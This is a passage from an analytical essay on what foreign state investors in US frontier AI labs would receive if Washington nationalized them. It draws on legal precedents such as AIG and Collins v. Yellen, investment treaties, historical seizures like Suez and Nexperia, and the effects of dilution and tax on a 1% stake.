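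Porcaro mentions OpenAI as another company where control and ownership are separate. The government could try to take the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors without taking any shares. Taking control of SpaceX would cost much more. In the simplified 100-share version of SpaceX described earlier, a buyer would need 24 of Musk's 42 high-vote shares for a majority of the votes. At SpaceX's listing valuation, 24% of the company was worth over $420 billion. Even that assumes the shares would keep their ten votes each if the government owned them.

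### How shareholders fared at AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government has taken control of large listed companies before without paying their shareholders. In September 2008, the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve offered it an $85 billion loan and demanded 79.9% of the company in return. AIG's board accepted, which reduced a 1% shareholding to about 0.2%.

Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand AIG stock in exchange for its loan, but awarded Starr nothing. The judge reasoned that without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality as well, ruling that the claim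 belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders, and AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The government made a profit of nearly $23 billion on the rescue.

The same rule could be a serious obstacle for a foreign fund. If the government forced a lab to issue it shares at a low price, the right to sue might belong to the lab rather than the fund, and the government could by then control the lab's board.

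Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept their shares but lost the profits. A federal agency took over management of both companies in September 2008 under a law Congress had passed that summer. The Treasury promised them money and received a special class of stock that paid a 10% dividend. In August 2012, when the companies were starting to earn large profits again, the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that each company had to give the Treasury almost everything it was worth above a small reserve. Over the next four years the Treasury received about $124 billion more than it would have under the old terms.

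In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' main claim, that the agency had exceeded its powers. The 2008 law let the agency act in the public interest as well as the companies', and barred courts from interfering while it did so. The justices didn't decide whether the change was a taking, but an appeals court rejected that claim in another case the following year. In 2023, however, a jury found that the change had violated the contractual rights of some of the shareholders and awarded them $612 million, about half of one per cent of the extra money the Treasury had received.

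These cases are imperfect guides to a seizure of a healthy AI lab. AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac all needed rescuing, and much of the government's legal defence rested on that. Anthropic, by contrast, has about $131 billion in cash even before the public offering, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so a long fall in revenue could still force it to ask for help. A foreign fund would then be in much the same position as Starr.

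*Collins* is more worrying for foreign holders because Congress could write a similar statute for AI emergencies. It could let an agency manage a lab in the national interest and limit what courts can review. Shareholders would still own their stock but might never receive the profits.

### The price on the day

If the government takes shares outright, it owes their fair market value on the date of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a listed company, the stock price is the obvious starting point. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders and the government would have to argue over its value using funding rounds and forecasts. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* that the damage from a seizure can be difficult or impossible to measure, even for an established business.

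A market price includes possible enormous future profits, weighted by how likely investors think they are. Suppose investors think a lab has a one in ten chance of a breakthrough that would make each share worth $600, and that each share will otherwise be worth $30. If nobody expects a seizure, the price is 0.1 × $600 + 0.9 × $30 = $87, close to Anthropic's price soon after it listed. At that price, a foreign fund with 170 million shares, or 1% of a company of Anthropic's size, has a stake worth $14.8 billion. If the breakthrough comes and the fund still has its shares, the stake is worth $102 billion.

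Now suppose the government learns of the breakthrough and takes the company at the market price before anyone else finds out. The fund gets $14.8 billion and the government gets the other $87 billion. The fund has in effect borne the risk of failure for years and then lost the payoff.

Investors who saw this coming would pay less for the shares in the first place. Let *q* be the chance that the government seizes the lab in this way if the breakthrough occurs. The share price *P* must then satisfy

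*P* = 0.1 × [*qP* + (1 − *q*) × $600] + 0.9 × $30.

| Chance of a seizure after a breakthrough | Share price today | Market value of the fund's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $87 | $14.8 billion |
| One in two | $60 | $10.2 billion |
| Certain | $30 | $5.1 billion |

If a seizure is certain, the shares are worth only what they would be worth if the lab failed. Shareholders would never receive the $600, and their compensation would be based on a market price that already reflected that loss. A government could therefore pay the full market price every time and still eliminate the value of the upside.

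American courts try to prevent part of this by generally ignoring any price change caused by the expected seizure, so the fund should in principle receive $87 a share, not $60 or $30. But it would have to prove what the price would otherwise have been, which is hard when investors have worried about nationalization for years. The fund could also argue that a fair price assumes a buyer who knows the relevant facts, including the breakthrough. That argument might raise the payment a great deal, but the evidence for it would probably be secret.

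If the government waited until the breakthrough was public, it would owe $600 a share, or about $10 trillion for the whole company. No government could easily pay that, so it would have good reason to act early or look for a cheaper route, such as Porcaro's. A fund compensated for one lab could reinvest the money in another. It would lose its exposure to AI's profits only if the government nationalized the other labs too, or if the seized lab was so far ahead that the others hardly mattered.

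### Which foreign holders have a treaty

International law also protects some foreign shareholders. Investment treaties usually require compensation for expropriation, and many let an investor bring a claim against the government before an arbitration tribunal instead of in that government's own courts. Treaty protection varies widely among the countries with money in American labs.

| Country | Main holders | Agreement with the United States | Who can bring an international claim |
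|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | MGX, Mubadala | Trade and investment framework only | Nobody |
| Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority | Trade and investment framework only | Nobody |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Trade and investment framework; a short 1933 agreement | Nobody, in practice |
| Oman | Oman Investment Authority | Free trade agreement, in force since 2009 | The investor, through arbitration |
| Singapore | GIC, Temasek | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | The investor, through arbitration |
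| Japan | SoftBank | Friendship treaty of 1953 | The Japanese government, at the International Court of Justice |
| Taiwan | TSMC Partners | Friendship treaty of 1946 | Nobody, in practice |

The framework agreements set up regular talks but don't protect property, so Abu Dhabi's funds, which own parts of all three leading labs, have no treaty of their own to rely on. They could try to invest through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the Singapore agreement lets the United States deny its benefits to shell companies owned by outsiders.

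GIC and Temasek are better protected. The Singapore agreement covers shares and counts the state as an investor, which avoids the doubt about state funds in American constitutional law. It also requires the United States to treat Singaporean investors no worse than American ones. That would help most against a law that voided only foreigners' shares, when American co-owners would have the least reason to object. But compensation is again the fair market value just before the expropriation, so a tribunal wouldn't award GIC the later profits either.

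Security exceptions weaken these promises considerably. The Singapore and Oman agreements let each side take any measure that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. That wording leaves most of the judgement to the government, so a tribunal might check only whether it had acted in good faith. The United States would almost certainly describe the seizure of a frontier lab as a security measure. GIC could then lose in arbitration but still bring its constitutional claim in an American court.

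Japan's older treaty has a narrower exception, for measures that are "necessary" for security, and doesn't let the government decide for itself what is necessary. In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that it could judge whether a measure met the same standard in a friendship treaty between the United States and Iran. SoftBank can't bring a case there, so Japan's government would have to sue its most important ally. Taiwan's treaty is still in force under American law, but Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations and can't use the court. The treaty also might not cover TSMC Partners, because the company is registered in the British Virgin Islands.

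The treaty with Iran shows that a judgment may be worth little. Iran sued in 2016 after American courts used Iranian state companies' assets to pay victims of terrorism. The United States gave notice in 2018 that it was leaving the treaty. In 2023 the court ruled that the United States had broken its obligations and owed compensation, but that the court had no jurisdiction over the largest sum, about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. An ally would have more influence in Washington than Iran does, and would probably use it before going to court.

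### Who wants to nationalize the labs

Some of the clearest calls for nationalization in 2026 demanded that investors be paid little or nothing. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich owners. When readers took one of his columns for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies. The act no longer authorizes seizures, and the Fifth Amendment rules out confiscation in peacetime, so the plan would need a new law and a court willing to rule that the shares were worthless.

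A court might decide that shareholders were owed little or nothing if the labs had already failed. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders consider that case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They propose turning failed labs into public research institutions and running their data centres like utilities, with no "golden parachute" for investors. The Constitution wouldn't require one if the share price were near zero. Schneier and Sanders wrote in August, when technology stocks were falling, and Anthropic's listing three months later made such a collapse look less likely, at least for now.

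In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard assumes that once the stakes are high enough, the US government can nationalize a lab whatever the law says today, by rewriting statutes, declaring an emergency or using its power to take property. That seems right about statutes, but Congress can't repeal the Fifth Amendment by itself, so foreign shareholders would still have some claim to payment.

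Leading politicians have mostly discussed partial ownership. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund under one proposal, while Anthropic stayed out. Senator Sanders's bill would create a much larger public stake of 50%.

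Opponents include defenders of free markets and critics of the president. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support, and that competition would suffer. He objects to government stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for handing the government shares in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

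## What happened to earlier foreign stakes in strategic companies

No government has nationalized a frontier lab yet, but some have taken over other strategic companies in which foreigners held large stakes. Some of those foreign investors had earned good profits for decades before the takeover. What investors received after a takeover depended heavily on how much harm they or their governments could do to the state that carried it out.

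| Foreign stake | Size | What ended or suspended it | What the owners got | Cost to the state that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the Suez Canal Company | 44% | Egyptian nationalization, 1956 | £E28.3 million for all shareholders; the company kept its assets abroad | Frozen assets, an invasion and a closed canal |
| Britain in Anglo-Persian Oil | 53% at first | Iranian nationalization, 1951 | £239 million for the company, mostly from other oil companies | Most of its oil exports for three years |
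| German owners of American firms | Up to 100% | US seizure from 1917 | Most of the property or sale proceeds, from 1928 | Little |
| Interhandel in General Aniline and Film | About 90% | US seizure, 1942 | Roughly $120 million in the 1960s | Little |
| Four American companies in Aramco | 100% | Saudi buyout, 1973–80 | A negotiated price and continued access to oil | Little |
| Russia's central bank reserves | About $300 billion | Western freeze, 2022 | Nothing so far | Disputed |
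| Wingtech in Nexperia | 100% | Dutch intervention, 2025 | Nothing so far, though it remains the owner | A shortage of chips for carmakers |

### Britain's shares in the Suez Canal

In 1875 Britain paid about £4 million for the shares that Egypt's nearly bankrupt ruler, Khedive Ismail, held in the company that ran the Suez Canal. According to Hansard (1907), the record of British parliamentary debates, the purchase covered 176,602 of the company's original 400,000 shares.

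Britain's Suez Canal shares were a very good investment. Ismail had already given up the dividends until 1894, so Egypt paid Britain 5% a year on the purchase price until then (Gladstone, Hansard, 1881). In the year to March 1898, the shares brought in £688,917, about 17% of what they had cost. By March 1910, they were worth £35.3 million, nearly nine times the purchase price (Hansard, 1910).

Britain's shares in the Suez Canal Company gave it much less control than income. The company's rules limited any shareholder to ten votes, and Britain initially got three of the 24 board seats, although the Victorian Web calls the stake a controlling interest "for practical purposes". In an 1876 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, one critic complained that Britain would be an ordinary shareholder and would still need a fleet to keep foreign warships out of the canal. Britain occupied Egypt in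 1882, and its troops did far more than its shares to secure the canal.

The last of those troops left in June 1956. Six weeks later Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company, saying the tolls would pay for a dam at Aswan. Britain and France froze Egyptian assets and then invaded with Israel, but American and Soviet pressure made them withdraw. The canal stayed closed until April 1957.

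In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the Suez Canal Company's shareholders £E28.3 million, about $81 million, in instalments. The company's right to run the canal would have expired in 1968 anyway, so its owners lost 12 years of tolls. The timing fits the sceptics' theory of broken promises well, since Egypt nationalised the company as soon as the balance of power on its own territory had changed. But Britain had collected dividends for about 60 years by then.

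### Anglo-Persian Oil

Britain got more control when it bought into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which produced oil in Iran. The Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, and in 1914 the government put £2.2 million into the company. The Spectator (1914) reported that Britain would get most of the share capital and two directors who could veto any board decision. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the stake at 53% and adds that the navy secured oil at much reduced prices for 30 years.

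By 1951 the British government had received £49 million in dividends from Anglo-Persian and, because the company was British, £175 million in tax. Iran had received £118 million for all the oil the company exported. A foreign shareholder in an American lab would be in a worse position than Britain was, because most of the corporate tax would go to the United States.

Iranians thought the division of oil revenue was unfair. Mahdavi (2014) calculates in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* that Iran kept about 27% of its oil revenue between 1943 and 1951, while Saudi Arabia kept 62%. Iran's parliament rejected a modest increase and nationalized the industry in 1951. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Britain also used threats and a blockade to stop Iran from selling its oil abroad. In August 1953, the CIA and Britain's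 MI6 helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh.

Under the settlement of 1954, a group of foreign companies took over production. The British company kept 40% of the venture. According to Hansard (1954), the other members agreed to pay it £214 million for the remaining 60%, and Iran agreed to pay £25 million. Iran's payment was a £76 million claim minus the £51 million that the company owed Iran. According to a telegram published by the US State Department, Iran could pay it in ten annual instalments without interest. In a statement reproduced in *Agreement Reached with AIOC*, the company said it had not claimed lost future profits from Iran because it still had its 40%.

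The company's shares rose from £5 in October 1951 to £18 after Iran ratified the deal. Britain, which still owned about half of them, did remarkably well for an investor whose main asset had been nationalized, but it needed a navy, influence over the world oil market and American help to do so. No foreign holder of AI shares could put comparable pressure on the United States.

### Aramco's gradual sale

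The American owners of Aramco, the company that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, made concessions earlier and lost less. In December 1950 they agreed to split profits equally with the Saudi government. Mahdavi describes how the US Treasury bore part of the cost, because money that Aramco would have paid in American income tax went to the Saudi king instead.

Saudi Arabia acquired 25% of Aramco's operations in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. It paid a price based largely on the book value of equipment and other assets, which excluded the oil still in the ground. The four companies that had owned Aramco, now part of Chevron and ExxonMobil, continued to buy large quantities of Saudi oil and earned fees for technical services.

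This is probably the best outcome a foreign holder could expect if a government was determined to own the company. For an investor in a US lab, the equivalent would be a negotiated sale with guaranteed access to the lab's models. But Aramco's owners had bargaining power because Saudi Arabia still needed the company's engineers and the owners' customers.

### German-owned firms in the United States

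The seizures that most resemble what a lab's investors might face took place in the United States. After entering the First World War in 1917, the country appointed an Alien Property Custodian to take charge of German property. His job at first was to look after it, but in 1918 Congress gave him broad power to sell it. That December he auctioned the American business of the German drug and dye maker Bayer for $5.3 million. Bayer didn't recover full rights to its name in the United States until 1994, as part of a $1 billion purchase.

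The Custodian also sold several thousand German chemical patents for about $250,000 to a foundation that licensed them to American firms. In 1928 Congress agreed to return 80% of the seized property to its German owners and temporarily hold back the rest. If the Custodian had already sold a business, its former owner could get back only money.

In 1942 the US government seized about 90% of the shares in General Aniline and Film, a Delaware company that made dyes and photographic film. It argued that the shares really belonged to the German chemical group IG Farben. A Swiss company, later called Interhandel, claimed the shares and said it had cut its ties with IG Farben in 1940.

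Interhandel sued in 1948. The lower courts dismissed the case because Interhandel failed to produce a Swiss bank's records, which Swiss secrecy law stopped it from handing over. The Supreme Court revived the suit in 1958. Switzerland had meanwhile gone to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1959 that Interhandel must first finish its case in the American courts. Interhandel and the US government settled in 1963. The government sold the shares in 1965 for about $329 million, and Interhandel received a little over a third.

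Interhandel, a company from a neutral country, waited more than 20 years for part of the value of its shares, and the United States controlled the business throughout. The courts gave Interhandel enough leverage to obtain a settlement. But the case should worry any state fund with disputed links to an American adversary, because the main argument was about who really owned the shares. MGX's connections with other Abu Dhabi firms that have invested in China could raise the same question in a war over Taiwan.

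### Frozen Russian reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026) reports that Euroclear had €204 billion in sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet at the end of September.

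Russia still owns its reserves, but it doesn't receive the income from them. Euroclear invests the cash from Russian bonds that have matured. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) puts Euroclear's income from the Russian assets at €3.6 billion so far in 2026, 6% less than in the same period of 2025. Since 2024 the European Union has taken most of the profit and used it to help Ukraine.

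European governments have been much more reluctant to take the Russian money itself. In an August 2026 letter, EU foreign ministers reopened the possibility but accepted that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (2026)). Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that transferring about €185 billion, more than 80% of its balance sheet, could bankrupt the company (Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026)). Russia's central bank is also contesting an EU rule that blocks its claim for €200 billion (Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026)).

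This long hesitation supports Bostrom's view that confiscation harms countries that want others to trust their financial systems. But Russia has gone more than four years without the use of its money. In 2024 the US Congress went further than Europe by authorizing the president to confiscate Russian state assets under American jurisdiction, although the two countries were not at war.

### Nexperia

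Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, which carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it for about $3.6 billion. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to gain a veto over Nexperia's major decisions, because he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe.

A week later the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended the chief executive. It also placed almost all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, so Wingtech could no longer vote them. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch government that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from US export restrictions.

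China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November 2025 the minister suspended his order. The case is good evidence that a foreign government can protect an investor if it controls something the other side urgently needs. China had much more leverage over Nexperia than Stargate UAE gives Abu Dhabi over OpenAI.

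Wingtech didn't regain control of Nexperia, because the Dutch court's measures stayed in force. In November 2026 the court added measures to shield Nexperia from its owner, Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reports. The court banned Wingtech from interfering in daily operations and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in a Chinese court, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) puts the maximum total penalty at €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

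Wingtech has also fought back in China, where a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $330 million) in assets of Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Even so, Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% in 2026 by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

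Officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that the officials deny planning to split up the company, while Wingtech says they proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations. Wingtech remains the legal owner and has received no compensation. This may be the most relevant recent precedent for AI investors, since the Netherlands is a rich democracy with strong courts and was not at war with China.

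### When governments expropriate

Individual cases can't show how often seizures happen or what makes them more likely. The best statistical evidence comes from the oil industry. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) covers the industry worldwide from 1960 to 2006. A VoxEU summary of an earlier version reports 73 nationalizations up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s.

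The researchers tested whether nationalizations were more common when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when a country had weak political institutions. They measured institutions by the limits on executive power and the level of democracy. Both predictions held even with country fixed effects, which essentially compare each country with itself at other times. The same country was therefore more likely to seize oil companies when prices were high or its institutions had weakened.

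One theory explains why a government might seize an oil company that it could tax instead. In principle, the government could agree to a tax that rises with the oil price. But it would also be the one enforcing that agreement, so only its interest in future revenue would stop it from taking everything now.

Suppose a foreign company normally earns $100 a year and pays half of it to the government. If the government seizes the company, it gets all $100 this year, but poor management reduces the company's income to $40 a year afterwards. The government gains $50 now and loses $10 in every later year. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, those losses are worth $100 today, so it leaves the company alone. Now suppose a price spike triples profits for one year. The government would gain $150 by seizing the company and lose the same $100, so it seizes it.

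If profits instead triple permanently, the government still gains $150 now, but its later losses also triple, to $30 a year. Those losses are worth $300 today, so it is better off leaving the company in private hands. By this reasoning, a US lab would be in most danger during a temporary surge in profits, or if officials thought they could run it almost as well as its current managers.

Mahdavi's study covers 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and estimates the chance that a country would nationalize in a given year. It defines nationalization as the state setting up a majority state-owned oil company. The study uses a Bayesian logistic regression, which combines the data with prior estimates from earlier research and expert interviews.

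| Change in conditions | Estimated chance of nationalization in a year |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to three standard deviations above average | From about 1% to 4% |
| Country moves from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3% to less than 1% |
| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | From 1% to just under 5% |

Nationalizations also came in waves. Countries were more likely to nationalize companies if others had done so the year before, perhaps because they then had less reason to fear retaliation. The United States would not have this protection if it became the first country to nationalize a frontier lab.

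An annual risk of 1% would add up to about 10% over ten years, though there is no good reason to apply the oil figures directly to AI. Mahdavi doesn't claim to have established cause and effect, and creating a state oil company doesn't always mean confiscating foreign property. The model's estimated risk for the United States peaked at 10% in 1974, but the country never nationalized its oil industry. Canada, another rich democracy, created a state oil company in 1975.

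### What a seizure costs later

*Contingent Credibility* (Allee and Peinhardt, 2011) examined whether governments lose foreign investment after they mistreat investors, using data from 1984 to 2007 on countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Investment treaties increased foreign investment only if investors did not later take the government to the World Bank's arbitration centre. Foreign investment fell in countries that faced such claims, and it fell further in those that lost their cases.

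Other problems may explain part of the effect. Argentina, for example, faced dozens of claims after its 2001 financial crisis, and the crisis alone would have frightened many investors. Shim, Jung and Owen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes*, also argue that the response should vary by industry. A dispute makes a country look riskier, but it may also create an opening for the harmed company's competitors. If the United States forced a Gulf fund out of a lab, a Japanese investor might want to buy the shares.

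The American record offers little evidence that seizing foreign assets deters investors severely or for long. The United States seized German property in 1917 and 1918, and New York still became one of the world's main financial centres in the 1920s. But investors could treat those seizures as a consequence of war, and they might be less forgiving if the United States took shares from friendly countries in peacetime.

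### How far the record applies to American labs

The United States has far more foreign investment to lose than Egypt or Iran did. Foreigners owned about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024. American courts are also stronger than those of most countries in the oil studies, and the country's two large seizures of foreign companies came during world wars. An uncompensated seizure from Singapore or Japan is therefore unlikely in peacetime.

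The past foreign owners who did best after a seizure had bargaining power that today's AI investors, apart from TSMC, mostly lack. Britain could stop Iran from selling oil, and Aramco's owners could help Saudi Arabia sell its oil. GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority would have to rely much more on courts and on the United States' concern for its reputation.

The record also overrepresents failures, because when a government honours a foreign stake, there is no court case or crisis for historians to study. In 2009 an Abu Dhabi state fund and the American chipmaker AMD created GlobalFoundries out of AMD's factories. The fund soon bought AMD out, and Mubadala, which took over the holding, still owned about 80% of the company in 2025. GlobalFoundries makes chips for the US military, but the US government let Mubadala keep its majority and awarded the company up to $1.5 billion in subsidies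 in 2024. Mubadala's stake is much larger than any foreign stake in a leading AI lab, though GlobalFoundries has never earned the enormous profits that might tempt a government to take it.

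## How much of AI's profits the shares would capture

Even if no government interfered with a foreign stake, its owner would receive only a small part of AI's value to the world. Customers keep much of that value, and suppliers, employees and the US Treasury are paid before shareholders.

The table below shows a hypothetical year in which three labs' products are worth $20 trillion to their users, about a sixth of current world output. The figures are not a forecast.

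| Who gets the money | Amount | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, because the products cost less than they are worth | $12 trillion | $8 trillion, the labs' revenue |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Staff and other costs | $1.47 trillion | $2.53 trillion |
| US federal corporate tax, at 21% | $0.53 trillion | $2 trillion |
| The labs themselves, to reinvest | $1 trillion | $1 trillion, paid to shareholders |
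| The other shareholders, with 99% | $990 billion | $10 billion |

A foreign state that owned 1% of each lab would receive $10 billion, or 0.05% of the total benefit. The US government would collect 53 times that amount in tax without owning any shares.

### Customers, suppliers and staff

The first line of the table may overstate what the labs would earn. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, the three labs would make $400 billion from $20 trillion of benefits, and a 1% holder could get at most $4 billion. A few labs protected by the high cost of training models might keep more than the average innovator did, but only if they didn't compete hard on price.

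Much of Anthropic's money goes to suppliers. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, well above its revenue of $4.58 billion, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*. Revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Anthropic still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to computing capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice.

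Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers far more than it has ever earned. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* cites a total of about $900.9 billion from the final prospectus, including at least $121.3 billion for Google, at least $110 billion for Amazon and up to $120.5 billion for a subsidiary of SpaceX. Zinner notes that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due within a year of September 30. That is 87% of Anthropic's roughly $81 billion in annualized revenue at the end of October.

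Some suppliers also own shares, and their contracts may be worth more to them than their dividends. Amazon's contract brings in at least $11 billion a year for ten years. Its 14.6% stake would bring in as much only if Anthropic paid out $75 billion a year in dividends. Part of the contract money only covers Amazon's costs, however. TSMC probably gains much more from making AI chips than it ever will from its Anthropic shares. A country that supplies the industry can therefore profit from AI without owning any of the labs.

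Employees receive part of their pay in shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) lists options on about 1.77 billion shares and another 1.07 billion shares of restricted stock that Anthropic has promised to recipients once they meet certain conditions. At the offer price, the restricted stock alone was worth about $89 billion, or nearly $17 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

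Pay in stock makes profits harder to judge because it uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. He also cites a Bloomberg figure of 11% for its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out pay in stock, which probably explains most of the gap between this profit and the official loss.

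A lab's reinvested profits can still benefit shareholders by raising the share price. But Anthropic's plan is to use AI to build better AI, and according to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. A lab in that position might have to reinvest nearly all its profits for years just to keep up with its rivals. Its shareholders would then depend on later buyers paying for profits that nobody had yet received.

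### Dilution for a 1% holder

Anthropic (2026) announced the offer price for 980 million shares, of which 956,351,354 were new and 23,648,646 were being sold by existing shareholders. Bercea identifies those sellers as the seven co-founders. Only the new shares dilute other shareholders, because the founders' sales transfer shares that already exist.

Bercea puts the number of shares at 13.22 billion after the offering and the private sale, apparently excluding the 147 million extra shares the banks had an option to buy. Subtracting the new shares leaves about 11.95 billion before the two sales, so a 1% holder had about 119.5 million. The table assumes this holder bought no more shares.

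| Event | Total shares | Holder's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offering | 11.95 billion | 1.00% |
| Anthropic sells 956.35 million new Class A shares | 12.91 billion | 0.93% |
| Founders sell 23.65 million existing shares | 12.91 billion | 0.93% |
| Anthropic sells 313.25 million Class N shares privately | 13.22 billion | 0.90% |
| Banks use their option on 147 million new shares | 13.37 billion | 0.89% |
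| Anthropic issues every share it has promised to staff and others | About 18.3 billion | 0.65% |

The holder would have had to buy about 14.2 million shares, for almost $1.2 billion, to stay at 1% through the offering and the private sale. Both sales were at full price, so the holder's percentage fell but the stake kept its value. The promised shares in the last row matter more because they would reduce the stake by over a quarter, and many of them go to staff in exchange for work, not cash.

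"1% of Anthropic" is also ambiguous, because it can mean 1% of existing shares or 1% of the fully diluted count, which includes promised shares. At the offer price, 1% of the 13.22 billion existing shares was worth $11 billion. The company's $1.5 trillion valuation uses the fully diluted count, and 1% of that was worth $15 billion. On the fully diluted count, a 1% stake fell only to about 0.92% in November.

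More dilution is likely because Anthropic plans to give shares worth about 5% of the company to a new charitable fund that would address AI's wider effects, including lost jobs. At the offer price, the gift would be worth about $75 billion, of which a 1% holder would bear about $750 million. SmartAsset says the board may approve further gifts as the company's value rises.

Anthropic may also need to sell more shares to pay for computing. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $117 billion in November, which together cover little more than a quarter of its commitments. If it raised another $300 billion at the offer price, the 0.65% stake in the last row would fall to about 0.55%.

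### American tax on foreign shareholders

The US government can reduce every shareholder's income by raising the corporate tax rate. In the $20 trillion example, raising the rate from 21% back to 35%, where it was until 2017, would cut after-tax profits by about 18%. If the labs still paid out half of those profits, the 1% holder would get $8.2 billion instead of $10 billion. American shareholders would lose the same percentage, but their government would have the extra revenue to spend on them.

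The United States also taxes dividends paid to foreign shareholders, normally at 30%, though a tax treaty can lower that rate. For example, a Japanese company that holds American shares directly pays 10% or less. TSMC Partners would probably pay the full 30% because it is registered in the British Virgin Islands, which has no such treaty.

Foreign governments usually pay no US tax on dividends from American companies, because Section 892 of the Internal Revenue Code exempts their income from American stocks and bonds. The exemption is particularly valuable to the Gulf funds and to GIC and Temasek, because the United States has no general income tax treaty with their countries. Without it, one of these funds could owe $3 billion on $10 billion in dividends.

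The exemption covers investment but not commercial activity. It doesn't apply to dividends from a company engaged in commercial activity if the foreign government owns at least half of that company or has "effective control" of it. In December 2025 the Treasury proposed a broad definition of effective control, under which a minority shareholder with enough power over a company's decisions could lose the exemption. A fund with 1% of a lab and no special rights is unlikely to be affected. But the proposal, like the CFIUS rules, gives state funds a reason to stay passive.

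In 2025 the House passed a tax bill with a much harsher change, section 899, which would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes the bill defined as unfair to American companies. Governments of those countries would also have lost the section 892 exemption. Congress dropped the provision that summer, after the United States reached a compromise on corporate taxes with the other G7 countries. But an ordinary budget bill could still remove the exemption, so foreign governments can't rely on it to protect a permanent share of AI's profits.

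If a lab bought back stock instead of paying dividends, foreign shareholders could sell it some of their shares and avoid the American tax on dividends, because the United States generally doesn't tax foreigners' gains from selling shares. A shareholder that did this repeatedly would keep its percentage stake only if the other shareholders sold in the same proportion.

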